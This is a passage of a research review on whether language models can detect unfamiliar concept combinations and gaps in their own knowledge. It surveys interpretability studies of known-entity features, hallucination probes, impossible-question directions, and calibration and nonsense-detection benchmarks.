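A semantic parser translates a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. In *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*, Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021) directly tested whether detectors can identify new combinations in a parser's input. They knew of no earlier work on the problem. They used SCAN and CFQ, the datasets that withhold combinations from training, so they knew which combinations were new. They report that simple detectors performed well on both datasets and that an ensemble of different kinds of model performed even better. This is encouraging, but both datasets use artificial language with a limited vocabulary, where a new combination probably stands out more than it would in ordinary text.

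*Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification* (Lin, Liu and Shang, 2023) measures a parser's uncertainty about each piece of a sentence's meaning. The parser, based on the language model T5, turns a sentence into a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are relations. For "The boy wants the girl to believe him", one edge marks the girl as the person who believes. Because the parser writes the graph as a string, the probability of a node depends on everything written before it. Lin, Liu and Shang therefore take several candidate graphs, weight them by likelihood and average the node's probability across them. If a node has a probability of 0.9 in a graph weighted 0.5, 0.8 in one weighted 0.3, and 0 in one weighted 0.2 because that graph lacks the node, the estimate is 0.69.

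These estimates predicted errors well on two collections of text. The researchers set aside the pieces about which the parser was almost certain and sorted the rest by confidence. In the least confident groups, the parser was right less than half the time, while an older parser based on grammar rules was right more than 90% of the time. Low confidence could therefore be used to decide when to switch to the older parser. The study tested rare constructions and text from different sources, but it did not establish which structures were missing from T5's training. It therefore shows that local uncertainty can predict errors, but not that it can identify new combinations.

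A model can learn to recognize which unseen combinations are more plausible. Dhar and van der Plas (2019), in *Learning to Predict Novel Noun-Noun Compounds*, used a corpus of books sorted by decade. They trained models on pairs of nouns from the earlier decades, and on corrupted pairs in which a random noun replaced one of the originals. For example, "water absorption" could become "water fox" or "blanket absorption". They then used the models to rate unseen pairs. About 85% of the new compounds that the best model predicted appeared in the books of the 2000s, and the researchers estimate from human ratings that another 5% were plausible.

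The corrupted pairs reuse familiar nouns, so a model has to learn something about how nouns fit together. The task was still fairly easy because two random nouns seldom make a sensible compound. It also differs from detecting novelty, since "glass canoe" and "water fox" may both be new, but the model should accept only the first. A similar score might help a language model reject invalid combinations, but it would not help the model recognize that a combination is new when it involves two drugs that doctors could plausibly prescribe together.

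More recently, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on models of program code in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*. They changed various properties of the programs that the models had to classify. Changing the syntactic structure, which is how the elements of a program are arranged, reduced accuracy by 12.6% to 15.7%, yet no detector had an AUROC above 0.59. This change resembles a recombination of familiar parts, but it varied the overall mix of structures and did not withhold specific combinations. The models, such as CodeBERT, are also small and old. There seems to be no published test of these detectors on current language models using questions known to combine familiar concepts in a new way.

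### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Detecting that an input is new is a different task from predicting that the answer will be wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed one score for both tasks, and some inputs are both new and answered incorrectly. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tries only to predict whether a model will answer correctly when the inputs change.

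In experiments by Ren and colleagues, unusual inputs did not always lead to poor outputs. The legal sentences that every detector missed were among the best translated, so missing them did no harm. On BBC articles, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.26 with human ratings of the summaries, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, while the relative distance of the summaries had almost none (0.05). On dialogues, which were far from the training data, the correlation for perplexity fell to 0.07. When the researchers pooled articles and other texts from several sources, the correlation was 0.30 for perplexity, 0.39 for relative distance and 0.42 for a combination of the two.

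Distance was useful in the pooled test because the model summarized unfamiliar kinds of text less well. New combinations are less consistently linked to errors, since a model can work out many of them. The code models had the opposite problem, making more errors on the changed programs while the detectors barely reacted.

Training a model to be uncertain about everything unusual can also make it worse at recognizing familiar categories in an unfamiliar form. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to give uncertain predictions on a set of outliers. It became better at detecting most kinds of new category, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered images of familiar categories.

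## What a model's internal activity reveals before it answers

A model might answer a question about a new combination of concepts as fluently as any other question, even though its hidden states contain a signal that knowledge is missing. Probes can find such a signal, but researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the answer to learn whether the model uses it. Most of this work concerns single names, facts about one person or place, and questions that break a formal rule. None of the studies below withheld a combination of known concepts from training, so any combination in them can only be presumed new to the model.

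### How a familiar name releases an answer

Few of the numbers in a hidden state mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites each hidden state *x* as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d*ⱼ is a fixed direction, and *a*ⱼ measures how active that direction is. Training penalizes every *a*ⱼ above zero, so only a few directions are active at once. These directions are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can recognize, such as the sentiment of a text.

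Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for features that respond to whether a model knows an entity. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known ones. A feature active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85 for players. They then compared features by their lowest score across the four types and picked the highest, which ruled out features that worked only for, say, players. The best features were in the middle layers. One responded to known entities of all four types and another to unknown ones. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

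The unknown-entity feature was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, but also on "20 Angry Men" and on a supposed Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The words in these titles are common, so the feature can respond to a wrong combination of words, not only to rare strings. However, these examples are hand-picked, and each title names a single thing and closely resembles a famous title. By contrast, a question about two drugs contains two separate names, and the model may recognize both.

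Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by steering it, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it normally refused to answer. It refused almost all of them when the researchers added the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply when they stopped the model from writing anything to the hidden state along that direction. Adding the known-entity direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown but reduced refusals only slightly across all the questions. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The added vectors were about twice as long as an ordinary hidden state, so these experiments show that the features can cause a refusal but not how much they contribute in normal use.

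The features also affect how the model looks up facts. Early layers combine information about a name at its last token. Attention heads (components that move information between positions) in later layers then copy facts about the entity to the position where the answer begins. These heads attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to the name, even when the entity was famous.

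The hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. In "Does lansoprazole interact with ceftriaxone?", the hidden state at "lansoprazole" can't reflect the later mention of ceftriaxone. Any signal that the pair is new must therefore appear at "ceftriaxone" or later. A feature that only recognizes familiar names wouldn't detect the new pairing, because both names are familiar.

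In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, mapped which features raise or lower the activity of others, and checked the map by changing features in the real model.

The first example is Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognize. When asked to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model wrote "Pickleball". When asked the same thing as a question in a chat, it apologized and wrote that it could find no record of him. Features for the chat format directly activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that default. Other features favor naming a sport, but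 for Batkin they are too weak to override the default.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, which are active by default, and the model replies "Basketball". The model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing suppresses those default features, so it doesn't need to detect that it lacks knowledge of him.

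### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

The same mechanism can produce a false answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, the model said it could not confidently name one.

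Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. The researchers then reversed the state of these features in all four cases:

| Question | Normal reply | Change to the "known" features | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppressed | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
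| Batkin's sport | Declines | Activated | A seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| A paper by Batson | Declines | Activated | An invented answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Suppressed | Declines, once the suppression is strong enough |

So recognizing Karpathy's name helped cause the false answer. Once the model had started to answer, a famous paper on deep learning was a reasonable guess.

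Activating the "unknown name" features unexpectedly failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong to have any effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes.

Lindsey and colleagues also doubt that the mechanism involves much self-knowledge. The model distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names, but beyond that it may be "simply making a plausible guess of what it is likely to know". Such a guess is often right, because a model has usually learned many facts about people or things whose names appear often in its training data. The guess has no such basis when a question needs a separate fact about a combination. Lansoprazole and ceftriaxone are both common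 drugs, so each name should help suppress the "can't answer" features whether or not the model has learned anything about the pair. This prediction follows from the mechanism, but they did not test it.

Karpathy's case isn't a clear example of a new combination either. He has written papers, and training text about deep learning very likely mentions both him and the ImageNet paper, sometimes together. The model lacked, or failed to retrieve, the link between him and the title of a paper he wrote.

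Claude 3.5 Haiku can react to a pair of concepts when it has learned something about that pair. It will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for using both because it has learned that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. No such fact is known about an unstudied pair of chemicals, so the model would need to react to the lack of one.

A model's internal activity can also show it working out an answer from parts. When completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model wrote "Sacramento". Detecting an intermediate step like this might help identify combinations whose answers the model can derive, where abstaining would be a mistake. In this example,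 though, the model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so its answer came partly from association.

### Recognizing athletes without getting them right

If internal familiarity mainly tracks names, it should separate known from invented people much better than it separates right from wrong answers about known people. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested both distinctions on four versions of Bielik, a Polish family of language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each group. Each prompt asked for one sentence saying who or what the name referred to.

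Besides training probes, Brzezinka measured how widely activity spreads across the neurons of a layer at the last token of the prompt. If neuron *i* has activation *a*ᵢ, its share of the total is *p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ². The inverse participation ratio is then

*IPR* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ²

and 1/*IPR* is the effective number of active neurons. Four equally active neurons have shares of 0.25 each, so *IPR* is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one neuron has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the effective number falls to about 1.06. A second measure is the entropy of the shares. Neither measure needs labelled examples or more than one pass through the model.

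In all four groups, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and probes reached 0.99 to 1.00. These figures come from the best layer, and choosing the best of many layers produces high values by chance. But the figures are far higher than chance would usually produce. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the whole selection, the best result exceeded 0.70 to 0.74 only 5% of the time.

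Invented names may also stand out because they are odd strings. Unusual spelling does affect internal activity. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model on stories without typos and found that nearly 30% more features became active when every word contained a typo. In the Polish tests, the two measures separated obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models could hardly describe either, so the oddness of the invented names probably contributed. It can't explain the main result, because the measures separated famous names from real but obscure ones just as easily (0.96 to 1.00).

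Brzezinka tested whether the signal also tracks correct answers by sampling five answers about each athlete and having an AI model grade those about the famous ones. The table uses the more lenient grading, in which an answer can leave things out but fails if it misidentifies the athlete or invents a major achievement. An athlete counts as right only if all five answers passed.

| Bielik model | Famous or invented athlete? (spread of activity) | Right or wrong about a famous athlete? (spread of activity) | Right or wrong about a famous athlete? (probe) | Famous athletes it got right |
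|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it gave consistently correct answers about only six of the famous ones. In a typical error, it identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly but then said he had won a world championship, which he never did.

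The values in the middle columns were calculated from only 42 athletes, so chance could easily produce values around 0.75. The probe's 0.93 on the largest model is more interesting, but that model was wrong about only nine athletes, and Brzezinka calls the result suggestive. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. However, this was measured on all 126 athletes, including the invented ones, so familiarity may explain part of its success.

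Despite this signal, the models refused only twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals. But given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Differences in training therefore probably explain why Bielik kept answering.

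Gemma's refusals also matched familiarity better than correctness. Under stricter grading, it answered correctly all five times for only seven famous athletes. For 28 others, it neither refused every time nor gave five correct answers. A model trained to act on its familiarity signal can therefore avoid making up many answers about unfamiliar people but still make mistakes about people it recognizes.

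Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, found a similar gap in the Pythia models, whose training text is public. They searched that text for a sample of the names they tested. The median count was between 112 and 1,989 for real names and between 0 and 2 for invented ones, depending on the type of fact. In models with more than two billion parameters, probes separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90. Under the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, speakers should be informative but assert only what they know, so someone unsure where a cyclist was born could retreat to "a region in his country". The larger models rated specific places as more likely than such vague but correct answers, even for invented people. Pythia models have no chat training, so this result shows how they continue text, not whether a chatbot would decline to answer.

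### False answers that resemble recall

Karpathy's case suggests that some false answers come from the same process as true ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), using LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 factual prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They sorted wrong answers by how much each depended on the name in the prompt. Answering "Chicago" for Obama probably reflects a real association, since he lived and worked there, while "Portland" for an unknown Brenda Johnston may just be a guess at a plausible city.

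To measure this dependence, the researchers blocked the flow of attention from the name to the last token and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before (*P*) and after (*Q*). They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match:

*JS*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

Suppose the probability of "Chicago" in a question about Obama is 0.8, and falls to 0.1 when the name is blocked. If all other answers are grouped together, the divergence between the two distributions is about 0.40 bits. If the probability of "Portland" for Brenda Johnston falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the divergence is less than 0.01 bits. A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406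 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well five signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. For each test, they trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and evaluated on 200 of each. The table gives AUROCs:

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
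| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well. The probes detected associated errors poorly, and the answer's probability and the name's popularity did no better than guessing on them. This fits Sun and colleagues' account that strong associations lead models to assign high probability to wrong answers. LLaMA concentrated its probability on a few answers for associated hallucinations and spread it widely for unassociated ones.

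The hidden states showed the same pattern. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the last-token states for correct answers had diverged, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, because each contained information specific to its subject. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) States for associated hallucinations had diverged just as much and largely overlapped with those for correct answers. States for unassociated hallucinations remained more similar to each other, at about 0.5, so a probe could learn a pattern they shared. The overlap between associated hallucinations and correct answers also makes it harder to train a model to refuse when it is about to produce an associated hallucination.

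Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They selected unassociated errors for their weak dependence on the name, so a probe that uses attention to the name was bound to do well on them. To address this, they altered the hidden states of the name and of the last token. This again had a strong effect on correct answers and associated errors, and a much weaker one on unassociated errors. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Because it is an average, many correct answers fall below it, and some "unassociated" errors may depend on the name as much as those correct answers do.

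Associated hallucinations become more common as the subject becomes more popular, measured by monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Among the least popular subjects, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. Among the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated hallucinations thus rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. Most errors about popular subjects were still unassociated, the kind a probe can detect, so a probe would be of some use there, but it would miss many of the errors that look most like knowledge.

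These results concern false facts about familiar entities. Such errors resemble failures on new combinations, because the model recognizes the parts and states a link between them that doesn't exist. However, an associated hallucination does not prove that the correct pairing was missing from training. Obama's birth in Honolulu is among the best-documented facts about him, so a model that answers "Chicago" was almost certainly trained on the right answer but gave one based on a competing association. Some new combinations may also lead to unassociated errors instead, which the existing signals might detect. Cheang and colleagues did not check the training text, so their study can't show how often each outcome occurs.

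### Questions that break a formal rule

Some invalid combinations show up much more clearly in a model's internal activity. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied mathematical and programming questions that can't have an answer. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined, but a model may answer 0. In Python, (1).startswith("1") causes an error because only text has a "startswith" operation, but a model may answer "True". Both expressions combine familiar parts in an invalid way.

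Du and Hu collected 16 kinds of impossible mathematical question and 8 kinds of impossible code, with answerable counterparts for comparison. They ran both sets through 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded a hidden state before each answer began. First they identified the 100 directions along which the states for answerable questions varied most, which mainly reflect topic and wording, and removed them. In what remained, they took the difference between the average state for impossible questions, μ*U*, and the average for answerable ones, μ*A*:

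*d* = (μ*U* − μ*A*) / ‖μ*U* − μ*A*‖

A new question's score is the cosine between *d* and what remains of the question's hidden state after the 100 directions are removed. This score separated impossible from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.939, ranging from 0.841 to 0.993 across the 22 combinations of model and subject. Without the removal step, the average was 0.907. Difficulty does not explain the result, because the same method reached only 0.61 when separating hard from easy questions. The direction was also present in versions of the models without chat training, where it reached about 0.98 on mathematics.

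Even a direction that works this well might not track the combination itself. If an impossible question asks for 7 ÷ 0 and its counterpart asks for 7 ÷ 2, the zero appears only in the impossible question, so a detector could be responding to the zero alone. Adding 0 ÷ 7, a valid calculation, would help rule that out. No single symbol could explain all 24 kinds of question, but several such cues together might explain part of the score. Du and Hu also did not check which expressions appeared in the models' training data, which almost certainly included division by zero in every case.

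The models often answered anyway. Du and Hu therefore compared *d* with the direction that leads chat models to refuse harmful requests, computed from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The average cosine between the two was 0.087, so they lie about 85 degrees apart. A model can thus represent a question as impossible without engaging the mechanism that produces safety refusals. The average cosine was higher, at 0.240, in the full hidden state, before topic and wording were removed. Du and Hu attribute most of the difference to similarities in the prompts' form.

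Models can also decline to answer through other mechanisms. A direction computed from cases in which a model did or did not object to an impossible question partly matched *d*, with a cosine of 0.40. Du and Hu's signal might also be connected to "can't answer" features like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they did not test for such features.

Steering showed that the direction can affect behavior. When Du and Hu added it while Mistral-7B was working on valid questions, the model began to treat some of them as invalid. When they subtracted it on impossible questions that the model had correctly flagged, the model often answered them instead. These changes were more frequent than with steering in a random direction, by 33 to 38 percentage points in mathematics and 35 to 44 points in code. Results for three other models were less consistent. On code, adding and subtracting the direction both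 had clear effects for two of them, but on mathematics neither worked for Qwen3-14B. Strong steering also often made the models' output nonsensical. AI models labelled most of the answers.

Both main experiments made the models worse, by causing them to reject valid questions or answer questions they had previously rejected. This is a sensible way to test causation, but it doesn't show that steering would fix the original problem of false answers. A broader and cruder test on 16 models did measure reductions in false answers, but Du and Hu treat it only as supporting evidence.

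### Why a missing fact is harder to register

A model can often work out from the question itself that the question is invalid. The cotangent is the cosine divided by the sine, and the sine of −540° is zero, so cot(−540°) requires a division by zero. A few rules of this kind cover an unlimited number of questions, and they appear often in training text, in textbooks and error messages. Different invalid questions can therefore shift the hidden state in a similar direction, which a simple probe needs in order to detect them.

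A missing fact offers no such rule. "Does lansoprazole interact with ceftriaxone?" has the same form as a question about a pair that researchers have studied for decades, and drugs are the kind of thing that can interact. The model could notice the gap only by trying to retrieve a fact and failing. But a strong association can supply a different answer instead, as in the associated hallucinations described by Cheang and colleagues, and the hidden states then look much like those of successful recall. Training text also rarely includes statements that nobody has reported on a given pair, so a model has few examples of such gaps to learn from.

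Du and Hu's tests outside mathematics and code fit this explanation but don't establish it. One set contained questions whose answers were missing from a passage in the prompt. Adding the direction computed for this set made the four models treat answerable questions as unanswerable only 4 to 24 points more often than adding a random direction did. The models also abstained on so few of the unanswerable questions that the researchers couldn't reliably measure the opposite change. But a fact missing from a passage differs from one missing from training, because the model can compare the question with the passage.

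The question about lansoprazole's blood group is probably closer to the formal cases. Like the Python expression, it applies a property to the wrong kind of thing, and a model that has learned which things have blood groups could use that knowledge to detect the error. When Du and Hu applied a related detector to everyday questions with false premises, its scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.90, so the signal carries over to some extent, but much less reliably than within mathematics and code.

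## Tests of released models: forecasting their own success and rejecting nonsensical questions

Most users of a language model see only its replies, so a signal inside the model helps them only if it changes what the model writes. Researchers look for such changes in released models mainly by asking a model how likely it is to succeed at a task that joins two skills, or by giving it questions that combine real concepts in a senseless way and seeing whether it objects. In nearly all of these tests, we can only presume the combinations are new to the model. One collection of recombined names is a partial exception, because its makers searched a public training text for every name.

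### Predicting success when a task joins two skills

Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested how well 16 models from eight developers assess their own limits. The questions cover eight domains: arithmetic, spatial, temporal, linguistic, logical, social, factual and procedural. A further 112 tasks, about four for each of the 28 pairs of domains, require skills from both domains at once. Wang asked each model, in a fresh conversation, to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it would answer such a task correctly.

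The Compositional Calibration Error (CCE) compares the quality of this forecast with that of the model's forecast for one domain alone:

*CCE* = (1/|*T*|) Σₜ ( |*p*∩(*t*) − *Acc*∩(*t*)| − |*p*ₐ(*t*) − *Acc*ₐ(*t*)| )

Here *T* is the set of tasks, *p*∩ is the model's confidence on a task that joins two domains, and *Acc*∩ is its actual accuracy. The terms with *a* are the same two quantities for the task's primary domain alone. A positive value means the model misjudges its success by more on combined tasks than in a single domain.

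Suppose a model answers 80% of arithmetic questions and 80% of social questions correctly, and states 80% confidence in both. If its errors in the two domains are independent, it gets both parts of a combined task right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If it also states 80% confidence on the combined task, it is overconfident by 16 percentage points. Its only mistake is failing to multiply the two probabilities, which it would also do if its training data contained thousands of tasks that join arithmetic and social reasoning.

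Other patterns of confidence give the same CCE for different reasons, as these invented models show:

| Invented model | One domain: stated / actual | Both domains: stated / actual | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its single-domain confidence | 80% / 80% | 80% / 64% | 0.16 |
| Multiplies the two probabilities | 80% / 80% | 64% / 64% | 0 |
| Is 30 points too confident everywhere | 90% / 60% | 66% / 36% | 0 |
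| Is too cautious about combined tasks | 80% / 80% | 48% / 64% | 0.16 |

The measure therefore has to be interpreted alongside the models' confidence and accuracy. On the 112 tasks, CCE ranged from 0.434 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.758 for Mixtral 8x22B. Every model had an average confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%, so all of them were overconfident by at least 19 points.

A CCE of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a CCE above zero. Each task contributes one term to the average, and a model that answers a task once is either right or wrong, so *Acc*∩ is presumably 1 or 0. If a perfectly calibrated model states 64% confidence on each of 100 combined tasks and gets 64 right, its forecast is off by 0.36 on those 64 tasks and by 0.64 on the other 36, for an average error of 0.46. If the single-domain term compares average confidence with average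 accuracy, it is zero for this model, and the CCE is 0.46. If that term is also computed task by task, a model that states 80% on single-domain tasks and gets 80% right has a single-domain error of 0.32, and the CCE is 0.14. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy is easier to trust because it is zero when the model is perfectly calibrated.

Individual models' scores also changed a lot between versions of the test. Kimi K2's CCE fell from 0.887 on an earlier set of about 25 tasks to 0.490 on the larger set, while Mixtral's rose from 0.647 to 0.758.

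Wang tried to control for difficulty by giving equal weight to tasks that join two of a model's strong domains, a strong and a weak one, and two weak ones. The average CCE was still 0.529, so the error doesn't come only from tasks in domains where a model is weak. But a task that joins two strong domains is harder than a question from either, as the 64% in the example shows. A stricter control would compare combined tasks with single-domain questions that the same model answers correctly equally often.

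Without that control, ordinary overconfidence about hard questions could explain the result. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured the stated confidence of 11 models on tests of varying difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. The researchers also gave the models a person's sex and minimum age, and asked them to guess the age at death and say how likely the guess was to be correct to within a given number of years. With the narrowest margin, average confidence was 34.2%, but the chance of success was only 9.6% according to official life tables. Narrowing the margin makes the question harder without adding any new concept. Confidence fell too little as the task became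 harder, and combined tasks would produce the same pattern.

The differences between pairs of domains fit this explanation. In MIRROR, tasks joining linguistic and social skills contributed an average error of 0.728, while those joining procedural and social skills contributed only 0.216. Each pair had about four tasks, so one or two unusually hard ones could produce much of that difference.

There is also no reason to think the combinations were new. Ordinary text contains many problems that combine arithmetic with time or language with social judgement, and Wang did not search any training data. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. MIRROR is good evidence that those models were bad at forecasting their success on combined tasks, but weak evidence about whether they could detect a new combination.

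Another experiment in MIRROR tested whether models act on knowledge of their weaknesses. Each task had two parts from different domains, and the model could answer each part itself, use a tool or pass it on. Wang measured how often the model chose to answer by itself in a domain where it was weak and got the answer wrong. The average rate was 60.0% without any help and 60.5% when the prompt included the model's own scores by domain. Adding instructions on how to use the scores reduced it to 51.4%. The rate fell to 14.3% when an outside program enforced the decision, but the model had no chance to fail at the tasks the program took away. The model would have handled about 39% of those tasks correctly. The more useful finding is that an explicit warning barely changed the models' behavior. Even if a model had an internal sign that a combination was new, developers might still have to train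 it to respond to that sign.

### Nonsense made from real terms

Peter Gostev created BullshitBench to measure how often models object to questions that combine concepts in invalid ways. His organisation, Arena, describes the second version as 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, each using real terminology in a structure that looks legitimate. According to Kew's *Can your AI model smell bullsh1t?*, the questions use 13 techniques, including a "plausible nonexistent framework" and a "misapplied mechanism". One legal question concerns the "fiduciary intensity" of parts of a board resolution. Directors have fiduciary duties, and intensity is a familiar idea, but lawyers do not measure fiduciary intensity.

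Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each reply:

- Green, or clear pushback: the reply identifies the question as incoherent and declines to go along with it.
- Amber, or partial recognition: the reply mentions a problem but still works within the premise.
- Red, or accepted nonsense: the reply treats the question as valid and answers it confidently.

The final score is the average of the three grades, and the judges agree about 80% of the time. The standard for green is deliberately strict. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Gostev did not count a reply as rejecting the premise if it opened with a disclaimer but then went along with the question for the rest of its length.

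In spring 2026, the share of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 configurations, where a configuration is a model at a certain level of reasoning. The best results for several developers differed widely:

| Model | Developer | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | xAI | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
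| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 2% |

By September 2026, the top score on the benchmark's own pages was about 95%, but the rise has been recent and uneven. Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Anthropic's scores then rose from 43% (Claude Opus 4.1) to 79% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and then 91%. Google's rose from 15% to 48%, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

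Larger models tend to do better, but size explains only part of the spread. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and scores 13%, while Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion and scores 78%. Arena suggests that developers can train models to reject nonsense. That seems likely, although the scores do not show which part of training is responsible.

More reasoning often did not help. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent analysis of 8,000 replies, compares 25 pairs of configurations, each pairing a model with a version of itself that reasoned more. More reasoning raised the score in eight pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no clear difference in six. It mostly helped models from Anthropic, Alibaba and xAI, and mostly hurt those from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot. Arena suggests this may be because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models use the extra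 reasoning to build an answer rather than question the problem.

### Detecting nonsense and refusing to play along

Another explanation, from Ashita Orbis, is that the benchmark rewards a style of refusal. Under its grading instructions, a reply that reinterprets the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers gets zero. A model that detects the problem but tries to be helpful therefore gets the same grade as one that misses it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then proposed a definition and built a scoring system on it. All three judges gave this reply zero.

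Such cases seem to be fairly rare. Among 3,242 red replies, 194 (6%) contained explicit wording such as "nonsensical" or "not a real concept". This figure is rough because it comes from an automatic search for phrases. Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* describes the whole analysis as an afternoon's work with an AI coding tool. The search also misses models that registered a problem without mentioning it. Moving the 194 replies from red to amber would barely change the gap between developers. On the scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's average would rise from 1.352 to 1.364 and OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782.

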